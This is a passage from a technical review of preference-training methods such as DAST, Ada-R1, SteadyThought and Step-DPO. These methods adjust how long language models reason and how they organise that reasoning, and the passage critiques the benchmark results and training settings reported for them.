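Here $p$ is the share of correct responses, $\bar L$ is their average length and $L_{\max}$ is the limit of 4,096 tokens. Suppose the model solves an easy question 19 times out of 20, in 800 tokens on average. The budget is 0.95 × 800 + 0.05 × 4,096, or about 965 tokens. If it solves a hard question 4 times out of 20, in 3,000 tokens on average, the budget is 0.2 × 3,000 + 0.8 × 4,096, or about 3,877 tokens. A question that it never solves gets the full 4,096 tokens.

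The next step scores each response by its length $L$ relative to the budget:

$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}\max(0.5-0.5\lambda,\;0.1)&\text{if correct}\\ \min(0.9\lambda-0.1,\;-0.1)&\text{if wrong}\end{cases}\qquad \lambda=\frac{L-L_{\text{budget}}}{L_{\text{budget}}}$$

For the two example questions, the scores are as follows.

| Response | Easy question, budget 965 | Hard question, budget 3,877 |
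|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Correct, 1,500 tokens | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.53 | −0.88 |
| Wrong, 1,500 tokens | −0.10 | −0.65 |

Shen and colleagues then keep at most two pairs per question, those with the widest gap in score. One contains two correct responses, with the shorter chosen, and the other contains two wrong responses, with the longer chosen to encourage the model to keep trying. They discard the 15% to 18% of pairs with the narrowest gaps and train on the rest with SimPO.

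The budget doesn't change which of two correct responses scores higher. A 500-token solution scores higher than a 1,500-token one even on the hard question, and SimPO uses only which response is preferred, not the size of the gap. The budget matters because the gap is four times as wide on the easy question (0.52 against 0.13), so the pair from the hard question is more likely to be discarded. Most of the training towards longer reasoning must therefore come from pairs of wrong responses, which are more common on hard questions. These made up only 9% of the pairs for the 7-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 32-billion-parameter one.

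A small share was enough to change the results. When Shen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the correct pairs alone, its MATH500 responses became 60% shorter and accuracy fell from 93.2% to 90.0%. With the wrong pairs alone, responses became 18% longer and accuracy was 94.6%. With the mixture, responses became 18% shorter and accuracy was 93.6%.

The token limit may help explain why so few pairs had such an effect. The 7-billion-parameter model normally averages about 4,000 tokens on MATH500, so a limit of 4,096 must have cut off many attempts at harder questions. An unfinished attempt counts as wrong, but because it is long, it gets the best score among the wrong responses. Many of the chosen wrong responses probably had no ending, and training on those would teach the model to keep writing.

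The run with only correct pairs also suggests that SimPO's small effect in Hong and colleagues' comparison may have come from its settings. Shen and colleagues trained on many more pairs, with ten times the learning rate and a $\beta$ of 200 instead of 2. By the same convergence condition, SimPO's updates at a $\beta$ of 200 would almost stop once each token's log-probability had changed by 0.015, about as early as DPO's did.

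### Results and an independent re-test

Shen and colleagues tested both models on three benchmarks, generating one greedy response per question. "Always shorter" is the uniform rule described above.

| Model and training | MATH500 accuracy (%) | MATH500 tokens | AIME24 accuracy (%) | AIME24 tokens | GPQA accuracy (%) | GPQA tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 93.2 | 4,039 | 60.0 | 10,603 | 48.0 | 8,021 |
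| 7B, always shorter | 89.8 | 1,891 | 53.3 | 8,291 | 50.5 | 6,068 |
| 7B, DAST | 93.6 | 3,309 | 70.0 | 10,804 | 51.5 | 7,684 |
| 32B, none | 94.4 | 3,782 | 73.3 | 10,955 | 65.2 | 6,410 |
| 32B, always shorter | 89.0 | 1,107 | 36.7 | 2,580 | 63.1 | 2,455 |
| 32B, DAST | 95.8 | 2,044 | 76.7 | 7,023 | 65.2 | 5,535 |

On the larger model, DAST shortened MATH500 responses by 58.5% at the easiest level and 40.8% at the hardest, so the cut depended on difficulty. The accuracy gains are less certain, because the rise from 60% to 70% on AIME24 is only three questions. Shen and colleagues also chose the share of pairs to discard by testing on 100 problems from MATH500, one of the benchmarks they report results on. They acknowledge that the method is sensitive to this setting. When they discarded nothing, responses hardly became shorter and sometimes became longer.

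Hong and colleagues later tested the DAST team's released 7-billion-parameter model on six mathematics test sets. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and averaged the results of 16 attempts per question on the two small sets, AIME24 and AMC23.

| Test set | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Tokens before | Tokens after | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.8 | 91.2 | 1,677 | 1,092 | −35% |
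| MATH500 | 92.2 | 91.2 | 4,223 | 3,563 | −16% |
| AMC23 | 88.0 | 87.7 | 6,966 | 6,422 | −8% |
| OlympiadBench | 56.8 | 55.3 | 8,789 | 10,339 | +18% |
| AIME24 | 51.5 | 50.8 | 13,411 | 15,430 | +15% |
| Minerva-Math | 36.8 | 36.0 | 5,926 | 8,119 | +37% |

The paper reports an average change in length of +11.38%, but this is the sum of the six changes. Their mean is about +1.9%. The averages for the other methods in the same table are true means, so the error makes DAST look worse by comparison. Even with the correct figure, the model's output was no shorter on average across these sets.

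The gain on AIME24 did not reappear. Accuracy was slightly lower on all six sets. On AIME24, the difference was 3 attempts out of 480.

### Are longer answers on hard sets a failure?

The model's responses became longer on the three sets where it had originally solved 37% to 57% of the problems, and shorter on the three where it had solved 88% or more. DAST was designed to produce this behaviour, so the increase in length alone does not mean the method failed. But the extra tokens did not improve accuracy. On Minerva-Math, the model wrote about 2,200 more tokens per problem and solved two fewer of the 272 problems.

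Part of the reason may be that DAST gives the largest budgets to questions the model never solves, where length makes little difference. He et al. recommend aiming length control at questions the model solves some of the time. The training pairs also contained no correct solution longer than the 4,096-token limit, although the model's usual AIME24 response is three times that length. The model could therefore learn to continue for longer without seeing a long attempt succeed.

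Pairs in which a longer correct response is preferred to a shorter wrong one could supply such examples, as they did for Sky-T1-32B-Flash. Shen and colleagues saw no gain from adding pairs of correct and wrong responses, but they report this test only for MATH500, where the 7-billion-parameter model already scored over 93%. The Sky-T1 team saw the benefit on harder benchmarks.

More reasoning can help on hard questions up to a point. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter R1 model's accuracy on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond rose from 41.4% with a budget of 2,000 tokens to 55.6% with 10,000, then fell to 53.1% with 16,000. The rise is about 28 questions and the fall about five, so the gain is much better established than the loss. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports larger losses from overthinking,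 averaging 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points of accuracy on benchmarks of mathematics, science and coding. These estimates come from interrupting six models every 256 tokens and sampling 16 answers each time. A model that writes more on hard questions may therefore be adding reasoning it needs or continuing past its best answer, and telling which requires measuring accuracy. In reinforcement learning, *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) reports longer answers on hard problems together with higher accuracy.

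### Ada-R1 and the choice between two styles

DAST adjusts the length of one style of reasoning. In *Ada-R1*, Luo, He and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to choose between a long style, with reflection and rechecking, and a short style that goes straight through the solution steps. They first compared the styles on problems from GSM8K, MATH and AIME, leaving out those that neither style could solve. On nearly half of the rest, long reasoning did not improve accuracy, and on some it lowered accuracy. The gains were mostly on problems that led to long responses.

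For the long style they used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They made the short-style model by fine-tuning a copy of it on 2,000 short solutions, which kept the parameters of the two models close enough to combine. The first stage merges them by taking a weighted average of every parameter:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{long}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{short}}$$

The merged model can write in either style, but it selects between them poorly. It answered 94% of a sample of MATH problems in the short style and scored 79.4% on MATH500, compared with 90.2% for the long model.

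The second stage is DPO on two kinds of pairs. For the choice of style, the researchers sample 12 responses to each problem from each of the two original models. The long style is preferred only if its accuracy is higher by more than a margin $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, for example, the short style is preferred if 11 long responses and 10 short ones are correct, because the difference in accuracy is only 0.08. If nine long responses and two short ones are correct, the long style is preferred. The researchers keep a random four of the 144 possible pairs of a long and a short response, so the preferred response is sometimes wrong.

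The other pairs train the model to be brief within the preferred style. They use the shortest correct response as the chosen one and the two longest responses as the rejected ones.

Ada-R1 and DAST treat problems that the model never solves in opposite ways. DAST gives them the largest token budget. Ada-R1's rule, as printed, marks the short style as preferred because both styles have zero accuracy, so the model learns to give up after little reasoning. Results from He and colleagues favour Ada-R1's approach for saving compute, at least on problems that really are beyond the model.

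The table compares the long model with Ada-R1 and with ordinary DPO on shortest and longest responses.

| Test set | Long model accuracy (%) | DPO accuracy (%) | Ada-R1 accuracy (%) | Long model tokens | DPO tokens | Ada-R1 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.9 | 86.0 | 90.3 | 1,014 | 360 | 260 |
| MATH500 | 90.2 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 3,534 | 2,334 | 1,468 |
| OlympiadBench | 54.4 | 55.2 | 52.4 | 7,492 | 5,309 | 4,889 |
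| AIME25 | 38.3 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 11,005 | 9,976 | 8,426 |
| Minerva-Math | 35.7 | 35.6 | 34.1 | 4,533 | 3,281 | 1,647 |

Ada-R1 cut length by an average of 51%, compared with 33% for DPO. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Ada-R1 cut it by 43%. Luo and colleagues also claim that Ada-R1 lost significantly less accuracy than DPO, with an average relative loss of 1.65% against 3.56%. But those figures match only the results on GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME25, three of the five test sets. Over all five, the average score fell by 0.9 points with Ada-R1 and 1.1 points with DPO, which is practically the same, so Ada-R1's advantage is in length.

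Most of the shortening came from the merge, which reduced MATH500 responses to 916 tokens. DPO then lengthened them to 1,468 tokens and brought accuracy back to the long model's level. On AIME25, DPO raised the merged model's accuracy from 21.7% to 35.8% while slightly shortening its responses. DPO therefore mainly taught the merged model when to use the style it had underused.

Ada-R1's cuts in length ranged from 74% on GSM8K to 23% on AIME25. This is weak evidence that it adjusts to difficulty, because ordinary DPO, which has no difficulty rule, also cut GSM8K far more than AIME25 (64% and 9%). Ada-R1's choice of style is stronger evidence. Luo and colleagues classed a response as long-style if it contained words such as "wait" or "recheck". On this measure, Ada-R1 used the short style for 72% of a sample of MATH problems and got 96% of those right, and it used the long style more often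 as the difficulty level rose.

They also looked for signs that the model makes this choice before it starts to write. They took its internal state at the last token of each of 500 prompts and plotted the states in two dimensions. After training, the problems suited to long reasoning were partly separated from those suited to short reasoning. The problems came from the training data, so the plot doesn't show how well the model would classify new ones.

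### A model that states its own budget

*Think in Blocks* (Zhu, Chen and Mao, 2025) trains a model to state how many blocks of reasoning it will use before writing them, with zero meaning a direct answer. A user can set a minimum or maximum, and the software removes numbers outside that range from the model's options. Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on the format, including a few examples with no reasoning and a few with a lot. It continues with DPO on pairs scored as in DAST, and then reinforcement learning.

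Unlike DAST, the DPO stage requires the chosen response to have no more blocks than the rejected one. This rules out most pairs that would favour a longer attempt at a hard question, so the stage can teach the model to use fewer blocks but can rarely teach it to use more.

The printed budget formula also omits DAST's factor of $(1-p)$. It would give the easy question in the earlier example 4,856 tokens and the hard one 4,696, if the average lengths are unchanged. The omission is probably a misprint, since the paper describes the budgets as favouring longer responses on harder problems.

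### Measuring overthinking and underthinking together

A test of adaptive length needs easy questions, where long reasoning is wasted, and hard ones, where too little reasoning causes errors. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes both. The easy set has 1,327 general questions from 72 subjects, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre rod is, and 133 easy MATH problems. The hard set has 550 puzzles of 11 types and 60 competition mathematics problems.

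On the easy half, a correct answer earns less the more the model thinks. The score for one response with $T$ thinking tokens works out as

$$\text{score}=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{T}{1000}\Big)\ \text{if correct},\qquad 0\ \text{if wrong}$$

so a correct answer after 200 thinking tokens earns 0.8, and one after 1,000 or more earns nothing. The hard half counts accuracy alone. If $A$ is the average score on the easy half and $U$ the accuracy on the hard half, the combined score is $F_1=2AU/(A+U)$, which stays close to the lower of the two. A model cannot make up for failure on one half by excelling on the other.

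The researchers tested 33 models. These results are from the October 2025 version and do not cover models released since. Some models have a thinking mode that users can switch on and off.

| Model | Easy: accuracy (%) | Easy: thinking tokens | Easy: score $A$ | Hard: accuracy $U$ (%) | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off | 96.9 | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking on | 98.3 | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 |
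| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off | 97.4 | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1 | 48.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking on | 99.3 | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.1 | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| o3 | 97.5 | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |

Thinking raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on easy questions by only 1.4 points while using 1,632 tokens per question, but it nearly tripled accuracy on the hard half. Part of that contrast comes from how the researchers chose the puzzles. They kept a type of puzzle only if a small Qwen3 model with thinking on beat Qwen3-235B with thinking off by more than 10 points. The benchmark also counts only tokens that a model marks as thinking, so it leaves out reasoning written in the answer itself. *Think Right* (2025) has since used the same scoring to evaluate another training method.

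Aggarwal and colleagues tested five methods of making reasoning more efficient, though not DAST or Ada-R1, in six combinations with two models. Accuracy on the hard half fell in five of the six, by up to 13 points. The exception was AdaptThink, which uses reinforcement learning. Adding an instruction not to overthink cut the Qwen3 models' thinking on easy questions by 23% with no loss of accuracy there, and reduced accuracy on the hard half by 1.1 points. A preference method that needs thousands of sampled responses should at least do better than that instruction.

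Another approach uses a router, a separate model that estimates each question's difficulty and switches thinking on or off. Across the Qwen3 models, the router raised the average $F_1$ to 46.9, from about 24 with thinking always on or always off. Perfect switching between the two halves would have given 61.2, so errors in judging difficulty lowered the score by 14.3 points.

The models' own judgement of difficulty was also poor. They thought longer about questions with numerical answers, even when the answer was a simple fact. Adding irrelevant options to a multiple-choice question increased thinking by about 42 tokens per option. Training on mathematics may not correct such habits elsewhere, since AdaptThink cut thinking tokens by 82% in mathematics but only 37% outside it.

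## Can preference training change how reasoning is organised, not only its length?

Preference training can probably change how reasoning is organised, but few experiments separate organisation from length. Models trained to prefer focused reasoning over wandering reasoning change direction less often and repeat fewer checks. In most of the training pairs, though, the focused response is also much shorter, and the trained models write less overall. The best evidence that organisation can change separately from length comes from an early experiment on general instructions, in which a model learned to use notes written before its answer, with little or no extra text.

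### Telling structure from length

In a chain of thought, a model may attempt a solution, check a result, switch to another approach or conclude. Two responses of 1,000 tokens can arrange these steps differently. One might follow a single approach to the end and check it once, while the other starts four approaches and finishes only the last. If a developer consistently labels the first kind as the chosen response, the model can learn the arrangement as well as the wording.

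After preference training, a model may switch approach fewer times only because its responses are shorter. Suppose it switches 12 times in 3,000 tokens before training and six times in 1,500 tokens afterwards. It still switches four times per 1,000 tokens, so only the length has changed. A lower rate is better evidence of reorganised reasoning, but if most switches came late in the response, the model could lower its rate just by stopping earlier. A stricter test would compare only the text before the first correct answer, on the same problems.

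### Removing unhelpful segments

An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely*, built preference pairs by editing a model's responses in three steps, one segment at a time. Before editing, they divided each response at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often mark a change in what the model is doing.

1. **Find a stopping point.** After each segment, they inserted a sentence announcing a sudden final answer and sampled ten short completions. The stopping point was the first segment after which all ten were correct.
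2. **Add a conclusion.** They deleted the later segments, added "Hmm, I think this is enough to derive the final answer" and sampled four endings. They kept the shortest correct one.
3. **Remove weak segments.** Llama 3.3 70B, which had the correct answer, picked out segments that were empty, needlessly repetitive or harmfully wrong. The researchers deleted a segment only if the reasoning model still reached the correct answer without it.

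They tried this on R1-Distill's and DeepScaleR's responses to 5,000 MATH training problems. Su and colleagues used the same two small models. Editing the responses that were already correct cut the computation spent on attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, by 47% and 40%. Length fell by a smaller percentage, because attention computation grows faster than length. If it grew with the square of length, a 47% cut would mean text about 27% shorter.

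Editing also turned 15.6% of R1-Distill's wrong responses and 7.8% of DeepScaleR's into correct ones. Many wrong responses contained a point from which the model could have reached the right answer. But finding that point required the answer key, so the result doesn't show that the models could have repaired their own responses.

An and colleagues sampled four responses to each training problem and built at most two pairs from them. To make the chosen responses, they edited the shortest correct samples, and also edited wrong samples when there were too few correct ones. The rejected response was the longest unedited sample. The two responses in a pair therefore differ in organisation and, by a large margin, in length.

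The researchers trained both models with SimPO. The table compares R1-Distill's results with those from training on preference pairs built with the Tencent group's rule, which keeps one round of reflection.

| Test set | Before: accuracy (%) | Before: tokens | Tencent rule: accuracy (%) | Tencent rule: tokens | Edited segments: accuracy (%) | Edited segments: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
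| GSM8K | 82.1 | 1,383 | 84.3 | 1,080 | 83.9 | 844 |
| MATH | 79.8 | 3,543 | 84.7 | 2,549 | 85.5 | 1,936 |
| AMC23 | 58.3 | 5,339 | 68.9 | 4,167 | 70.3 | 3,377 |
| AIME24 | 21.4 | 7,359 | 24.4 | 6,699 | 28.0 | 5,877 |
| AIME25 | 18.9 | 7,237 | 20.7 | 6,546 | 21.1 | 5,689 |

Editing segments shortened responses more than the Tencent rule did, with similar or better accuracy. On DeepScaleR, it cut tokens by 9% to 26%, and no accuracy score moved by more than 1.7 points. R1-Distill also wrote 29% to 57% fewer tokens on law, chemistry and engineering questions, although it was trained only on mathematics.

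An and colleagues suggest that R1-Distill's gains on hard problems came from training on repaired wrong responses, but the token limit is another possible cause. They capped responses at 8,192 tokens, and before this training the model averaged 7,359 on AIME24. If its completed responses averaged 5,000 tokens, about three quarters of its responses must have hit the limit. A model that writes less will finish more often, even if its reasoning is no better organised.

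Structure is measured as the average number of times "Wait" appears in a response. The model trained on edited segments generally had the lowest count, but it also gave the shortest responses on most test sets. The count would need to be divided by response length before it could show a change in organisation.

One printed example suggests that the model mostly learned to stop earlier. Asked for the angle between lines with slopes of 2 and 1/3, the untrained model soon reached 45 degrees, then repeated the calculation, solved the problem by a second method and listed its steps again. It used "Wait" four times in 1,790 tokens. The trained model used the same formula as that first solution and answered in 814 tokens, without a "Wait". Cutting off the untrained model's response after its first solution would have had much the same effect.

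*CAT* (2026), which weights preference pairs by the model's confidence as well as by correctness and length, gives a similar example. The trained model keeps one brief check that its answer is valid but no longer explores invalid candidates. This change is more selective than dropping all checks, but the evidence is again a single example.

### Staying with a promising idea

A model can also waste effort by leaving a good idea before finishing it, which is a form of underthinking. *SteadyThought* presents a method that trains a model to continue such ideas. The model's answers became shorter, because a model that finishes one approach doesn't need to start several others.

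The researchers first divide each response into thoughts. They mark a switch between thoughts where a paragraph starts with one of nine phrases, such as "another way", or where the model is very uncertain about its next token on both sides of a paragraph break. They measure this uncertainty with entropy, $H=-\sum_v P(v)\log P(v)$, where $P(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is high when many tokens are plausible.

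The model then receives the question and a single thought, $T_i$, and continues from there. During this continuation, the software makes words such as "wait", "but" and "however" almost impossible, so the model has to carry the idea through. If it reaches the correct answer, the continuation becomes the chosen response $y_w$, and the thoughts that originally followed $T_i$ become the rejected response $y_l$. The loss is SimPO's, with the thought added to the prompt:

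$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x,T_i)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x,T_i)-\gamma\Big)\Big]$$

From 1,051 olympiad-level mathematics problems, the researchers obtained 13,389 to 16,177 thoughts per model, but only 1,757 to 2,054 pairs. At least 86% of thoughts therefore failed the test or produced overly long text. Some may have failed because they depended on earlier thoughts, which the model did not have access to. Another language model classified about 8% of a sample of discarded thoughts as potentially viable. If these figures are roughly right, most switches did not abandon an idea the model could have completed, so banning all switches would be a poor remedy.

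The table gives the results before and after training. The first and third models are versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen.

| Model | MATH500 accuracy (%) | MATH500 tokens | AIME24 accuracy (%) | AIME24 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 82.0 → 83.6 | 4,385 → 2,691 | 27.5 → 30.8 | 11,273 → 7,577 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4 → 93.4 | 4,724 → 2,139 | 62.1 → 64.6 | 10,895 → 7,640 |
| R1-Distill 14B | 93.6 → 93.4 | 3,349 → 2,457 | 60.4 → 64.6 | 8,974 → 7,535 |
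| Qwen3-32B | 94.0 → 94.8 | 4,000 → 2,819 | 67.1 → 73.8 | 10,087 → 8,225 |

On GSM8K and a coding benchmark, average response length fell by 19% to 35%. The largest gain in accuracy was 11.4 points, for Qwen3-8B on coding, but much of it may not be due to the training. Without this training, the same model gained 9.3 points with a decoding method called TIP, which barely changed the length of its responses, so the baseline score may have been unusually low. A limit of 14,336 tokens per response could also have helped the shorter responses on AIME24, as in An and colleagues' experiment.

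The length reduction for Qwen3-8B on MATH500 depends heavily on the entropy threshold used to detect switches. Length fell by 55% at the chosen threshold of 1.3, but by only 27% at 1.0 and 25% at 1.6. *SteadyThought* describes the method as not highly sensitive to the threshold, which is fair for accuracy but not for length. The researchers chose the threshold for how well it detected real switches, not for its token count. Repeating the training run would show how much of the extra reduction was chance.

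### Did the models switch less, or only write less?

The researchers counted switches and words, both across all responses and on only the problems that each model solved before and after training. Both counts fell in both comparisons. Because the second comparison uses the same solved problems, an easier set of problems can't be the only reason the trained model switched less. But this comparison doesn't separate switching from length, since a shorter response has fewer places to switch.

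In the one printed example, Qwen3-8B went through 11 thoughts in 14,336 tokens before training, about 1,300 tokens each, and ran out of space without giving an answer. After training, it solved the problem in four thoughts and 7,413 tokens, about 1,850 tokens each. The average thought became roughly 40% longer, while the response became about half as long. The same pattern across the test sets would be good evidence that training had changed how the reasoning was organised.

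The same trajectory makes it unclear whether the method corrects underthinking or overthinking. The untrained model appears to have found the right values early and spent most of its remaining tokens verifying them, which is overthinking by the definitions used here. The rule for building pairs does not distinguish between the two. If a thought already contains a full solution, the continuation only has to state the answer, and the rejected text consists of later checks. Such a pair trains the model in much the same way as one that contrasts a short correct solution with a long one.

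Another concern is that the model might only have learned to avoid certain English words, which the software suppressed in the chosen continuations. The researchers tested this with Chinese mathematics questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model used 38% fewer tokens and Qwen3-8B used 58% fewer, while accuracy rose by 3.5 and 2.4 points respectively. If the models also reasoned in Chinese, this is good evidence that they learned more than to avoid those words.

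The recovery test examines structure more directly. A model that had learned never to switch approaches would do badly if it started with a wrong idea. The researchers collected responses whose first thought another language model had judged wrong, and had each model continue from that thought. The small model's accuracy rose from 13.2% before training to 20.3% afterwards, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 23.5% to 26.6%. Their continuations were about 30% shorter. The token limit may account for some of the gain, but the trained models could clearly still abandon a bad start.

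### Training on a whole response or from the switch onwards

*SteadyThought* also compares losses applied to the whole response with losses applied only to the text after a switch. These are the results on MATH500.

| Training | R1-Distill 1.5B: accuracy (%) | R1-Distill 1.5B: tokens | Qwen3-8B: accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 4,385 | 91.4 | 4,724 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, whole response | 80.4 | 2,650 | 91.8 | 3,181 |
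| Supervised fine-tuning, after the switch | 78.0 | 2,661 | 91.4 | 3,020 |
| DPO, whole response | 82.6 | 4,273 | 91.8 | 4,495 |
| DPO, after the switch | 82.8 | 4,428 | 92.8 | 4,594 |
| SimPO, whole response | 81.6 | 4,049 | 93.6 | 2,908 |
| SimPO, after the switch | 83.6 | 2,691 | 93.4 | 2,139 |

SimPO shortened responses much more when it acted only on the text after the switch. This may be partly because SimPO divides by the number of tokens it scores. Suppose the chosen response has 3,000 tokens before the switch and 1,000 after it. SimPO divides by 4,000 when it scores the whole response and by 1,000 when it scores only the continuation, so each token after the switch gets four times the weight. The greater shortening could therefore come from this extra weight as well as from restricting training to the continuation.

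DPO had little effect in either form. The researchers attribute this to its sensitivity to the difference in length within each pair, but its settings may matter more. The paper lists a single $\beta$ for each model, 2.0 for these two. If DPO used that value, 20 times the usual 0.1, its updates would almost stop once the gap between the two responses' total log-probabilities had grown by about 2.5. That is a tiny change per token in responses thousands of tokens long. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that DPO cannot teach a model to stay with an idea.

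### Learning to write thoughts before answering

Two years earlier, researchers at Meta and two American universities had used DPO to add a separate thinking section to the output of Llama 3 8B Instruct, which normally answered directly. In *Thinking LLMs* (2024), they called the method Thought Preference Optimization. They prompted the model to write its thoughts before its response, using one prompt that left the form of the thoughts open and another that required a draft response and an evaluation of it.

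For each instruction, the model wrote eight outputs, each containing thoughts and a response. A judge model scored the responses without seeing the thoughts. The outputs with the best and worst responses became the preference pair, so thoughts were preferred or rejected only because of the responses that followed them. The researchers repeated this for up to four rounds of DPO, with 5,000 new instructions each time, and penalised long responses when choosing the pairs. For comparison, they trained the same model in the same way to respond directly.

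Before training, the model gave worse answers when it wrote a draft and evaluation first. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 16.4% with this step and 24.9% when it answered directly. After training, the best results were 52.5% for answers after a draft and 48.4% for direct answers. The 52.5% came from the third round of training. By the fourth round, the score had dropped to 50.8%, which was 2.4 points above the best direct result.

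The advantage was less consistent on Arena-Hard. With the draft prompt, the thinking model scored 37.3% and the direct model 33.0%. But in two of the four set-ups, the best thinking model scored below the best direct one. The judge and thought prompt evidently mattered as much as adding thoughts.

Extra text does not easily explain the gain. After one round, the draft-writing model averaged 3,044 characters (1,613 of thoughts and 1,431 of response), compared with 2,787 for direct answers. The open-prompt model averaged only 2,244. By the fourth round it had also overtaken direct answers on AlpacaEval 2, though its lead of 1.8 points on 805 questions is within sampling error. In this experiment, the model divided a similar amount of text differently and did at least as well. The division came from the prompt, and DPO taught the model to use it better.

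Over four rounds of training, open-ended thoughts shrank from 815 characters to 314, and thoughts consisting of a draft and an evaluation shrank from 2,125 to 1,494. *Thinking LLMs* gives examples in which the thoughts had become brief notes that the response expanded.

Results on GSM8K suggest that the calculations had moved from the open-ended thoughts to the response. With the usual prompt, the two models trained with open-ended thoughts solved about 78% of the problems. When the instruction asked for only a number as the response, they solved 21.4% and 10.2%, compared with 57.2% before training. The draft-writing model did better, at 43.4%, perhaps because its draft could still include the working. Directly trained models also declined, from 69.7% to 51.3%, so a change in where the model calculates cannot account for the whole drop.

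Some models also learned to write several rounds of drafting and evaluation, although the prompt called for only one. When asked for a line of Python code to list prime numbers, one model wrote a correct first draft, but its second and third drafts were wrong. Judging only the final response gives a developer little control over what the thoughts contain.

Later researchers have used DPO to restore reasoning that a model leaves out. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that, after supervised fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote no reasoning in 64.5% of its outputs. The developers built preference pairs that differed mainly in the reasoning, not the final answer. Training on these pairs made the model fill in its reasoning and recovered part of an earlier drop in benchmark scores. Adding the missing reasoning changed the structure of the responses as well as their length.

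### Preferences between individual steps

Other methods apply preferences to even smaller units. In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary DPO penalises correct steps when it rejects a whole solution, because the first mistake often comes midway. In their method, GPT-4 or a person finds the first wrong step, which becomes the rejected response. The model then writes new continuations from the correct steps before it, and the first step of a continuation that reaches the right answer becomes the chosen response.

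The method uses DPO's loss, with the correct steps added to the prompt. Training on about 10,000 such pairs raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model from 61.7% to 64.7% on the 5,000 MATH test problems. A 7-billion-parameter version gained one percentage point. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) extends the idea from the first wrong step to every step, using scores from a separate reward model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) surveys further variants, including some that use tree search to estimate how good each step is.

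Higher accuracy doesn't show that these methods reorganise reasoning. In one training example, the rejected step adds 12 × 210 to −2,505 and gets 30 instead of 15. The chosen step divides by 12 and correctly finds the remainder. A model could learn from this pair to calculate more carefully, to choose a different method, or both. Researchers would have to classify the steps in a model's reasoning before and after training and compare their order to show a change in structure.

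Two other methods target organisation more directly. *HiPO* (2026) divides a response into clarification of the question, reasoning and answer, and gives each part its own weight in the preference loss. A developer could use this to place more emphasis on understanding an ambiguous question. *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (2025) looks for intermediate conclusions shared by several correct solutions and has a model rewrite the reasoning around them. The rewritten version is the chosen response, and the other correct solutions are the rejected ones.

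The chosen and rejected solutions in those pairs both reach the correct answer, so the preference is about how they get there. But the method also favours compact reasoning, so the model may just be learning to write shorter solutions. Researchers could reduce that possibility by pairing each rewritten solution with a correct one of about the same length, as Ziabari and colleagues did with fast and slow answers.

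## What does preference training for length cost in reasoning quality?

Training a model to write shorter reasoning reduces its accuracy only a little on mathematics problems that it already mostly solves, but can reduce it much more on hard ones. There are also possible losses that average accuracy doesn't measure. The model may become less likely to produce the chosen responses, it may lose some of its different ways of attempting a problem, and its written reasoning may become a poorer account of how it reached the answer. The evidence is most detailed for the first of these.

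### Likelihood displacement

DPO and SimPO train a model to widen the gap in likelihood between the chosen and rejected responses, so either loss can improve while the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose the chosen response has 1,000 tokens, the rejected one has 3,000, and both average a log-probability of −0.30 per token. If training then lowers the average to −0.31 for the chosen response and −0.32 for the rejected one, their total log-probabilities fall by 10 and 60, respectively.

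With $\beta=0.1$, DPO's margin grows by 0.1 × (60 − 10) = 5. The predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred rises from 50% to 99.3%, and the loss falls almost to zero. With $\beta=2$, SimPO's margin grows by only 2 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 0.02. Both objectives improve even though the chosen response has become about 22,000 times less likely.

That number sounds worse than it is, because any particular text of 1,000 tokens was extremely unlikely to begin with. The harm depends on which other texts gain the lost probability. If they are other short, correct solutions, the developer has lost nothing. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this shift benign displacement, and calls a shift to much worse responses catastrophic.

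They showed both kinds with single-token answers. The model read a statement and said whether it agreed, and the researchers trained it with DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants such as "yes" became more likely. When they trained OLMo 1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely. The catastrophic cases tended to occur when the chosen and rejected answers had similar meanings.

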